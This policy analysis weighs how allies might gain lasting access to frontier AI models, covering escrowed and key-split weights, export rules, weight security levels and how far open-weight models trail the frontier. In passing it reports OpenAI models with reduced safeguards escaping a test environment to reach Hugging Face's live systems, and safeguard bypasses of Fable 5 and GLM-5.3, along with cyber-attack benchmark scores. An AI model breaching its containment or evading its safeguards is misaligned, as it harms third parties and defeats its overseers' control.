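In November, Google said it would bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated as well, but gave no launch date. Marianne Janik, a Google regional vice president, said customers would no longer have to choose between advanced AI and control. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that Google warned its partners not to assume existing security approvals would cover Gemini in countries with strict rules, such as France. A French ministry might therefore have to wait for Google to adapt the model and then for French regulators to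 approve it.

These delays weaken the case for on-premises access as Google now sells it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months after the hosted version of Gemini 3.5 Flash and three months before the air-gapped one. An ally can run Kimi K3 on its own machines without a license that expires, although a defense ministry may have good reasons to avoid a Chinese model. On-premises access would be worth a promise not to train only if it included the developer's largest models soon after release, and no developer has publicly offered that to an ally.

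If the supplier stops renewing the license, the ally loses the model but can still use any hardware it owns. Two of the servers that Google requires for its connected version would have enough memory for Kimi K3, if the ally could link them with a fast network. Google's air-gapped system already runs open models from Mistral and Google's own Gemma family. An ally could install and test one of these models before any dispute began.

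## Holding a copy of the weights

Under an expiring license, the supplier keeps control of a model even when it runs in the ally's own building. An ally that can open its copy of the weights without the supplier's help needs no renewal, and no later order from Washington can switch that copy off. The supplier could offer less than this by leaving a copy with a third party, or by giving the ally an encrypted copy and dividing the key. It could also hand over a readable copy, with or without permission to train it further.

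### Copies in escrow

Software buyers have used escrow for decades. The vendor deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt. An AI developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way. The ally would use the API as usual and receive the weights only if access ended.

An ally fears other things more than bankruptcy, so the contract would need a different release condition, such as a loss of access for a set number of days through no fault of the ally. The number of days matters a great deal. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, so a 14-day condition would have released its weights during that dispute, while a 30-day condition would not have. Washington would probably want an exception for emergencies, but it considered the June order an emergency, so such an exception could have prevented release in that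 case too.

An American order can stop an agent in the United States from releasing the file. If the agent is abroad, the developer exports the file by depositing it, but the release could count as a second transaction, since the June letter to Anthropic also covered transfers within and between foreign countries. The original export license would therefore have to cover both the deposit and the release.

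A deposit loses value quickly. A copy of Fable 5 deposited in June would have been two versions behind by December. The agent should also load each deposit and compare its answers with the hosted model's, because a damaged or incomplete file would otherwise go unnoticed until the ally needed it.

### Dividing the key

The ally can also store the encrypted file while several parties hold parts of the key. Suppose the key is 42, chosen from the numbers 0 to 99. A computer picks a random number for the ally, say 88, and gives the supplier 54. The two numbers add up to 142, and the last two digits are the key. The ally cannot learn anything about the key from 88 alone, because every number from 0 to 99 is still possible. The same method works for real keys, which are far longer.

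The supplier keeps a veto under this arrangement, so the ally is hardly better off than if the supplier held the whole key. However, someone who stole the supplier's part of the key could not decrypt the ally's copy with it alone.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way around the veto in 1979. Draw a straight line on a graph so that its height at zero is the key, 42, and let it rise by 15 at each step. The supplier receives the height at step one, which is 57. The ally receives the height at step two, 72, and a neutral party the height at step three, 87. Any two of them can redraw the line. The ally and the neutral party see that it rises by 15 between their points, go back two steps from 72, and arrive at 42. One point alone is no use, since lines through it can have any height at zero. (Working systems use a form of arithmetic that keeps a single share from narrowing down the key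 at all.)

| Who must combine shares | Can the supplier block release? | What happens if one share is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and ally | Yes | Nobody can open the copy |
| Any two of supplier, ally and neutral party | Only if the neutral party refuses | The other two can open it |
| Any three of five: supplier, ally and three neutral parties | Only if two neutral parties refuse | Any three of the other four can open it |

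The two governments would struggle to agree on a neutral party. Washington would want one that refuses to act on a pretext, and the ally would want one that Washington cannot pressure. Spreading the shares among three neutral parties in different countries makes them harder to pressure but slows an urgent release.

Belfield suggests a similar technique for joint training projects, in which the chips start work only after every participating state has approved the run. He compares this to distributing a veto. A veto suits a decision to start something dangerous, but giving the supplier one defeats the purpose of holding a copy of the weights as insurance against that supplier.

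Dividing the key controls only the first decryption, because once the ally has the whole key, it can keep both the key and an unencrypted copy of the weights. The parties could instead combine their shares inside sealed hardware, which would run the model without revealing the weights. This would reduce the supplier's risk, but the ally would again depend on hardware it cannot fully control.

### Readable copies

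An ally with a readable copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable machines for as long as it can keep them working. The supplier does not see the ally's prompts and cannot slow the model down or replace it. The ally's testers can also study the model's internals, which developers rarely let outsiders do.

A contract may limit the ally to inference, but nothing in the weights file enforces that limit. A small fine-tuning job takes a few chip-hours, and nobody outside the building would notice it. The contract still has some force in a country with auditors and a free press, where a ministry would find it hard to keep a large training program secret for years. A careful supplier should still assume that any readable copy may be trained further.

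Holding the weights also removes the difference between public and restricted models when they differ only in their filters. An ally with the weights of Fable 5 could run them without Anthropic's filters and have something close to Mythos 5.

A joint British and American assessment from July 2026, summarized by Woodward and Rogoyski, helps to show how much holding the weights is worth compared with using a model that anyone can download. In the 32-step network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the top American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times.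 The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't fit ordinary API customers but is about right for an ally that holds the weights. The advantage was large in July, though it shrinks as open-weight models improve.

If the supplier also grants the right to train further, the ally can adapt the model openly and might keep it from becoming outdated as quickly. Anthropic made each of its older Sonnet models stronger than the last through later training alone, but it used its own methods, and the ally would have to find different ones.

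### What the file leaves out

The ally cannot work out the training method from the weights. The weights do not include the training data, so the ally cannot check in detail what the model learned from. They also lack the record of failed experiments that a developer uses to decide what to try next. A later report by RAND, the American research organization, on protecting such "algorithmic insights" explains that they are spread across code, documents, communications and people's expertise. This makes them harder to guard than weights and harder to hand over, even for a willing supplier.

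Supporting software is a smaller gap. The ally needs a description of how the model's parts connect, the table that turns text into tokens, and code that runs the model efficiently on its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the first US export rule to cover weights, argues that outsiders can often find model designs and supporting code in public documents, and can reconstruct them far more easily than they could train new weights. Good engineers could probably get the model running from the weights alone, but the developer's code would save them months and let each chip serve more users.

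The ally would miss the help of the developer's staff more. After Amazon bypassed Fable 5's filters, Anthropic trained a new filter in less than three weeks. An ally running its own copy would have to notice and fix such a problem alone. It would also have to contain the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, in what the company thought was an isolated environment. The models found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor isolation by the operators more than the models' abilities, and a ministry running its first frontier model could make the same mistake.

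The ally has no claim to the next version unless the agreement provides one. If it receives a single transfer, its lead over open-weight models may last only months.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

If the two governments fall out and the supplier asks for its weights back, the ally can return a disk. But copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the supplier can't tell from the disk how many other copies exist.

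Inspectors could watch the ally shred its drives. They could also test whether a particular machine still holds the weights, using a method that the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described in 2010. The inspector fills the machine's entire memory with random data, then requests a result that the machine can compute only if it has stored all of that data. If the result is correct, the machine has no room left for the weights. This works for a machine that the inspector knows about and whose total memory the inspector can verify, but it cannot rule out a copy on a drive kept elsewhere.

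Looking for signs that a copy of the weights is in use would not help much either. The 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3 use about as much power as a few dozen homes, so inspectors could easily miss them among a country's ordinary data centers.

A supplier can at least make leaks traceable by changing a few of the numbers in each recipient's copy before delivery, too slightly to affect the model's answers. A leaked file can then be traced to the recipient who lost it. A thief might blur this mark by training the model further, and tracing a leak does not recover the file. In practice, a recall depends on trust. Britain might well delete a model if the United States asked, because it values intelligence cooperation more than keeping an aging model. But a supplier should hand over readable weights only if it could accept the ally having them permanently.

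### Theft and the five security levels

Each additional copy of the weights raises the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that every site had an independent 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that exporting an advanced model adds some risk even when the recipient is a vetted organization in an ally with strong export controls. Belfield points to Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen and perhaps the most damaging of the spies who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project.

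Governments and developers usually discuss this risk in terms that come from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company that one of the authors runs. The report sorts attackers by their resources and defines five security levels to match:

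| Level | Attackers the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Developers have improved since, but they do not publish their RAND level. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Since May 2025 Anthropic has protected its strongest models under its own standard, which is designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers but not the most capable states. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying out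 a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 18 days. Leading developers are therefore probably around SL3, and SL5 is still a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the highest level into detailed requirements for data centers, reached only its first revision in 2026.

A developer that refuses to give an ally the weights on security grounds may thus be holding the ally to a standard it does not meet itself. Belfield points out that SL4 and SL5 require measures intelligence agencies already take and technology companies dislike: intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, and windowless rooms without personal devices. A British intelligence site might guard the weights better than an office in San Francisco. That is a fair reason to choose such a site over an ordinary ministry, but a thief could still steal whichever copy is less well guarded.

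The other two risks come from the ally itself. It might pass the weights to a contractor or a third country, or remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Contracts can forbid both, but the supplier probably could not detect either in time to prevent harm.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration tried to manage these risks with a January 2025 rule that required a license to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department would normally refuse the license because, it said, a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of the whole model. The rule placed no new restrictions on API access.

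The rule let organizations based in Britain and 17 other places, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, receive controlled weights without a license if they met specified security requirements. Poland, though a NATO member, was not on the list, so a request from Poland for an American developer's frontier model weights would have started with a presumption of denial.

It also covered models that allies trained themselves. If Britain had trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips covered by US export rules, the weights would have fallen under American export law. Britain could have used the model but would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Polish company.

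The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind and replace the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that Commerce would not enforce it in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, looked into the matter after a senator's request that November. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, and the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The office also found that the decision not to enforce the rule counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* still described the weights control as unenforced in 2026. If nothing has changed, Commerce could presumably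 revive it without writing a new one.

Reviving the rule would achieve less than intended, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below its threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer could not get under the threshold by relabeling part of the training. Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of these models anywhere without a license under this rule, though perhaps not those of Mythos and Fable. The rule also exempts open-weight models and closed models no stronger than the best open ones. That exemption makes sense, since nobody needs to steal a closed model when they can download an open one at least as strong, but it covers more closed models each time a better open one appears.

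The bureau called training compute a reasonable proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures. The June 2026 letter instead named two models. Mayer Brown thinks Commerce could next publish technical criteria in a holding category for newly controlled items, so that developers would know which models raise concern.

The 2025 rule lets people train an open-weight model further, with up to 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, before the result can count as a new controlled model. A bargain over restraint could use a similar limit to separate adapting a supplied model from training a frontier one. By the same arithmetic as before, training up to that limit would take about 14 million H100 chip-hours, cost about $35 million and occupy Isambard-AI for three and a half months. That is ample for adapting a model to a national language or to defense use, but it may be too generous for a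 supplier that worries about efficient training methods.

### Belfield's licensed copies

Belfield proposes a US-led project in which allies would share the cost of training frontier models. His proposal includes the most developed public plan for giving allies the weights. The project would train each model at a secure site, probably in the United States. Allies could then use the model through a central API, which Belfield considers safer, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state. That body would fine-tune the model for local purposes and run an API for its own country.

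He compares the training site to a uranium enrichment plant and the licensed bodies to power stations that receive the fuel. An international agency would check that nobody copies the weights or trains the model to do dangerous things, just as inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material.

The nuclear comparison is useful for thinking about institutions, but model weights are physically unlike nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and account for what a reactor uses up, so they can tell when some is missing. Copying a model removes nothing, so this kind of accounting would not detect it. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material also takes a large industrial plant, whereas someone with the weights can weaken a model's safeguards in an afternoon on a few chips. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the licensed body's computers and staff continuously. Sealed hardware could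 help them, but the license would then resemble on-premises deployment more than possession.

Belfield expects the United States to make the project's main decisions and consult its allies, who could object or leave. An ally that left could keep running any readable copy of the weights it already had, but one with only API access would lose the model. The type of access therefore also affects how seriously the United States would take an ally's objections.

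### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

Within NATO, one state already keeps its most dangerous technology on its allies' territory. By most public accounts, American B61 nuclear bombs sit at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them, and coded locks prevent anyone from arming them without authorization. In a war, allied pilots could drop some of the bombs, but only after the American president authorized their use.

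This resembles an encrypted copy of the weights whose use America can veto. The ally has the object nearby and trains to use it, but the supplier decides whether it works. The arrangement has lasted for decades, which suggests that allies will accept a veto when they value the protection enough.

But a bomb can deter an enemy without ever being unlocked, whereas a model is useful only while it is running. Somebody must therefore unlock the model every day, and each unlocking is a chance to copy it. The United States can also count its bombs and bring them home, as it did from Greece in 2001. Taking back the disks from an ally that has had readable weights achieves little, because the ally may have kept a copy.

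Britain's Trident missiles are a better comparison for a readable copy of the weights. Britain draws the missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, fits its own warheads and can fire them without American permission. It relies on the United States to maintain them, so a break in relations would weaken the force gradually, over years. An ally with readable weights would also still have a working system if support ended, although a frontier model becomes outdated much faster than a missile.

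The wartime atomic bomb project suggests that an ally negotiating for weights should also ask for places for its engineers inside the developer's laboratory, which might benefit it more in the long run. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the project, but as Belfield notes, the United States denied them access to the bomb afterward. Britain tested its own in 1952, with the help of scientists who could still use what they had learned at Los Alamos. Developers would resist such placements, probably because of this long-term benefit to the ally.

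### Transfers so far

No American developer is publicly known to have given a foreign government a readable copy of a closed frontier model, though a secret transfer to a close intelligence partner is possible. Foreign governments that run Google's models on air-gapped systems come closest, but they receive protected weights under license. Meta has allowed several allied governments to use its Llama models for defense work, but anyone can download those weights.

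The known cases closest to custody are American. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 model was running on the Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and had moved to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes it as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos did not say in its announcement whether its staff can read or copy the weights. The Pentagon has copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot shut down, but that does not establish that officials can read the weights or train them further. An ally requesting a readable copy with training rights would be asking for more than the US government is publicly known to have.

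## How the six forms compare

An ally gives up the same seven benefits of training whichever form of access it accepts. The table rates how much of each benefit each of the six forms replaces, from "none" to "all." The ratings are judgments based on the best terms developers are publicly known to offer. No foreign government is known to hold a readable copy of a closed frontier model, so the custody column assumes that the ally holds one and has the right to train it further.

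| | API capacity | Early testing | Fine-tuning rights | Defense version | On-premises | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Most | Little | Some | Some | Some | Most, at first |
| Quantity of use | Most | None | Some | Some | Most | Most |
| Confidentiality | None | None | None | Most | Most | All |
| Freedom to adapt | Little | None | Some | Some | Little | Most |
| Security of supply | None | None | None | Some | Some | Most |
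| Technical knowledge | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Income and bargaining power | None | Little | None | None | None | Little |
| Warning time | None | None | None against an order | None if an American company hosts it | 30 minutes if connected; possibly months if air-gapped | The copy keeps running, but updates can stop at once |
| What remains after revocation | Past answers and the software built around the API | Trained staff, test ranges and findings | Training examples, reward functions and test questions | The installed copy, if it is on the ally's own network | The machines, if the ally owns them | A working model that ages |

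Several of these ratings are debatable. API access gets "most" for capability because a customer can buy the best model on sale, even though Anthropic and OpenAI keep stronger ones to themselves. Fine-tuning gets "some" because the newest OpenAI model that customers can tune dates from August 2025. A defense version gets "some" because a foreign buyer might receive a reduced model and would struggle to prove it. On-premises deployment gets "some" because Google names only its smaller Flash models in its 2026 announcements for air-gapped systems.

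The "most" entry for API quantity assumes that the contract is being fulfilled, but a Pentagon priority rating could push the ally down the queue. The same entry for on-premises deployment and custody assumes that the ally has bought enough chips. A defense version keeps prompts confidential only on a network that the ally runs itself.

A defense version rates "some" for security of supply because Anthropic can refuse to supply the next copy, though it cannot switch off one already installed. On-premises deployment also rates "some" because the license eventually expires. Custody rates "most" rather than "all" because the ally still needs foreign chips.

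Custody gets "some" for technical knowledge because the ally's staff can study the model's internals but cannot learn from them how the developer trained it. It gets "little" for bargaining power because the ally would keep its model after a quarrel, and so can object more freely, but has nothing to sell. Early testing also gets "little" for bargaining power because AISI's skill may have helped Britain recover its access in October.

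Adding up the ratings would not produce a useful ranking, because users have different priorities. A tax authority mostly needs quantity, while an intelligence service would give up a good deal of capability for confidentiality.

### Pairs that complement each other

An ally gains most from combining two forms when the same event is unlikely to end both. API capacity and fine-tuning rights are a poor pair because one order to the developer would stop both.

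An escrowed copy of the weights complements API capacity. The API provides the newest model in quantity, and the copy helps where the API is weakest, in security of supply and in what the ally keeps if its access is revoked. The supplier also risks less than it would by handing over the weights at once, because the ally doesn't receive them while the service works. But the ally must have machines ready to run the model if the copy is released.

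An ally could also combine API capacity with a small on-premises installation. It would run its secret and most urgent work on its own machines and send everything else through the API. If both services ended, it could load an open-weight model onto the same machines. This fallback would be weaker than an escrowed frontier model, but the ally can already buy everything this arrangement needs.

Early testing would make a defense version easier to trust. Testers who had examined the original model with its safeguards off could compare its scores with those of the version delivered later. A large drop would give the ally grounds to ask the supplier for an explanation.

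### The value of retained weights after a cut-off

An ally that loses access to every closed model can still use the weights it has kept or the best open-weight model, whichever is better. Suppose the best open-weight model trails the frontier by *g* months and the kept weights are *m* months old at the cut-off.

After *t* months, the retained weights are *m* + *t* months old. The fallback still trails the frontier by *g* months, because other people keep improving it. The ally therefore trails the frontier by the smaller of *m* + *t* and *g*.

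If an ally holds brand-new weights and its fallback is a free download six months behind the frontier, after one month it trails by one month, instead of the six it would trail by with the download. After four months it trails by four. At six months the download has caught up with the weights, which no longer help. If the fallback is *g* months behind and the weights are already *m* months old at the start, they help for *g* − *m* months.

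The advantage starts at *g* − *m* and shrinks steadily to zero over the same number of months. On a graph this makes a triangle, with an area of

(*g* − *m*)² / 2

The saving is measured in months of lag times months elapsed. For *g* = 6 and *m* = 0 it is 18, so over six months the ally trails by an average of three months instead of six.

A sealed copy that expires after *w* months saves (*g* − *m*)*w* − *w*²/2, provided it expires before the fallback catches up. If the ally can improve its copy at a fraction *r* of the frontier's pace, the copy falls behind more slowly, and the saving becomes (*g* − *m*)² / (2(1 − *r*)).

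| What the ally has, with *g* = 6 | Months of help | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| API access only | 0 | 0 |
| A copy three months old | 3 | 4.5 |
| A new sealed copy that expires after three months | 3 | 13.5 |
| A new copy | 6 | 18 |
| A new copy that the ally improves at half the frontier's pace | 12 | 36 |

The formula squares the difference, so a copy only three months old loses three-quarters of its value. The sealed copy expires but still keeps three-quarters of its value, because the early months matter most. An ally negotiating for weights should therefore care more about frequent updates than about a permanent license.

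API access alone saves nothing, because the ally drops to the fallback as soon as access ends. Three months' notice, with the API still running, would save six months of lag for three months, which also comes to 18. But this works only if the supplier honors the notice period, and the June order took effect immediately.

The air-gapped version of Gemini 3.5 Flash was more than five months behind the hosted one when Google released it. Even if it had been a frontier model, it would have saved at most about 0.5.

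An escrowed copy would do better. Anthropic released its top models on June 9, September 1 and November 9, about two and a half months apart. If it had deposited each one on release, the latest deposit would have been a little over a month old at a randomly timed cut-off. The saving would have been about 11 if the agent released the weights immediately, and about 7 if the ally first had to go 30 days without access.

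### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that the ally loses every closed model at once. In June it would have lost only two of Anthropic's, and could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or another American developer's model. With a closed model that good to fall back on, the ally would have saved much less by retaining weights.

It also assumes that the cut-off lasts long enough for the fallback to catch up. The June shutdown lasted 19 days. Even compared with a fallback six months behind, a new copy would have saved only about 3.6 in that time.

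An ally without spare machines may not be able to run either model. Serving half a million officials with a model like Kimi K3 would take about 2,400 chips, and an API customer that had to order them after a cut-off could spend months with almost no AI.

Some months also matter more than others. In a war, the first weeks may matter more than the following year, which would make even a short license valuable. The pace of progress varies too. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* observes that Chinese models are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now."

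Finally, test scores may understate the true lag, *g*, and therefore the value of keeping a closed model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

### How far open-weight models trail

The newest general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index made by the testing company Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

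On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. The *g* in the calculation is therefore an average of a gap that grows daily and shrinks with each major open-weight release.

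The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an ally that refuses to run Chinese models has a fallback about six months behind instead of three. A new copy of a frontier model would save that ally 18, compared with 4.5 for an ally willing to use Kimi.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings on several kinds of task. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI has two studies of cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) from December.

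| Estimate | What the test measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability, best model overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability, best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
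| AISI, July | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Simulated network attacks | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time from the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June to the publication of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November. The two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than AISI's earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest network.

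CAISI gave a higher estimate, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI tested a different model with its own set of tests, so its figure does not contradict Raschka's. A general gap of three to four months and a cyber gap of five to seven months seem reasonable for planning at the end of 2026. All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could use or test, so the gap to the models developers keep for themselves is larger.

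The fallback is often cheaper to run. In July, AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

A model that trails the frontier overall can still beat leading models at a particular kind of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Yet by Raschka's measure, it was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out.

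AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target and take it over. The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview.

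| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber work a month earlier. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 Claude Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's tests in April. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so Kimi K3 trailed by more than five months on this test, compared with about three on the general index.

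Kimi K3 completed only one attack, but that means anyone can now download a model that can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The comparison has limits beyond the disabled safeguards on the American models. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 restricted which tests AISI and CAISI could run, and the model's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

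The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weak result. Closed models often refuse to write attack code, so a developer that trained on their answers would collect few good examples. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the cyber gap is not always larger than the overall gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from December overall but one from February on cyber tasks.

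An ally should therefore measure *g* separately for each kind of work it cares about. If the gap is three months for office work and six for cyber defense, a new copy of the weights would be worth four times as much for cyber defense as for office work.

### The risk that open-weight models are restricted

Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but governments can discourage its use and developers can stop releasing new ones. If new releases stopped on the day of the cut-off, the open-weight fallback would become outdated as fast as the retained weights. A copy that was new at the cut-off would then stay six months ahead indefinitely and save six every month, for a total of 72 in the first year instead of 18.

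In July, U.S. officials were considering using regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings against Chinese models, according to an Axios report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a license to use their technology. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

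By mid-October the government had not put these companies on the list. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a milder response of procurement bans, support for American open-weight models and technical defenses against distillation. An American ban would not directly bind a British ministry, but a contractor that also worked for the Pentagon might refuse to use a Chinese model. This is partly why Woodward and Rogoyski call the open-weight fallback more politically exposed than people assume.

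The case for restrictions grew stronger in the fall. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence also suggests the model is dangerous. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

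Beijing could also restrict the supply, since its October draft would let it control future releases. A shortage of money or chips could reduce it too. In May, Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. In November the United States issued rules to limit remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the rules work, Chinese developers will have less computing power for training.

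An ally can reduce this risk cheaply by downloading each leading open-weight model as it appears, checking the license and testing the model on its own machines. American models such as Ergo add some protection against a Chinese halt, but Washington could restrict those too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Washington would have to restrict any new American model before its weights were published.

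### Relying on access or building jointly

The sharpest disagreement is over whether any of these forms can make up for not owning a frontier model. Leicht thinks good access is enough for most states. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing for Uppsala University in Sweden, want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together.

Leicht separates three risks that call for different remedies. If a supplier raises prices, the remedy is competition among vendors and software that can switch models. If it restricts supply, the remedy is to buy from data centers in several countries and build some at home. If it cuts off access altogether, an ally needs secure data centers of its own for sensitive work and a weaker model to fall back on. Leicht suggests that European countries could keep the French developer Mistral in business as a shared fallback.

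Leicht's main worry about national models is that they fail slowly. A government that has invested a few hundred million in one will be tempted to wait another year rather than admit that it has failed, and meanwhile to push its ministries and companies to use an inferior product.

According to the table's ratings, Leicht's mix of suppliers and safeguards would provide most of the capability and quantity that training would have brought, and some confidentiality and security, but little technical knowledge and almost no income. In April, Leicht called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. In June, Washington cut off two models in an afternoon, and allies kept seeking access to the next ones. A short cut-off evidently harms the supplier less than Leicht expected, so it could happen again.

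*Access is Not Safety*, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wrote after the shutdown, proposes that countries, starting with a small group, pool chips, energy, researchers and data. With distributed training, data centers in different countries would work on the same model, so the group would not need to build one enormous site.

The essay's title refers to an argument outside the seven benefits. Mythos 5, the model Europe had badly wanted, behaved alarmingly in cyber testing in July. A member of a partnership would have a say in whether training rewards honesty and how quickly a developer pushes ahead, which a customer does not. Early testing gives an ally some influence over safeguards, but only after the developer has made the main choices.

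*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. It argues that states could share the large fixed cost of training and then each run the model on their own machines, which would give them confidentiality and freedom to adapt it. The essay also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, but this overstates the available talent because it includes people who have moved to American laboratories.

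Computing power is the harder problem. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing as the United States and expect the gap to remain substantial through 2030. They add that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer distributed methods at the scale of the largest models.

Joint ownership would not fully secure supply either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, remains exposed to American law because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington might also attach conditions to chip licenses if allies built a rival. Reuters obtained an undated draft of a State Department letter warning partners against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations, which could describe a joint laboratory. It is unclear whether anyone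 sent the letter.

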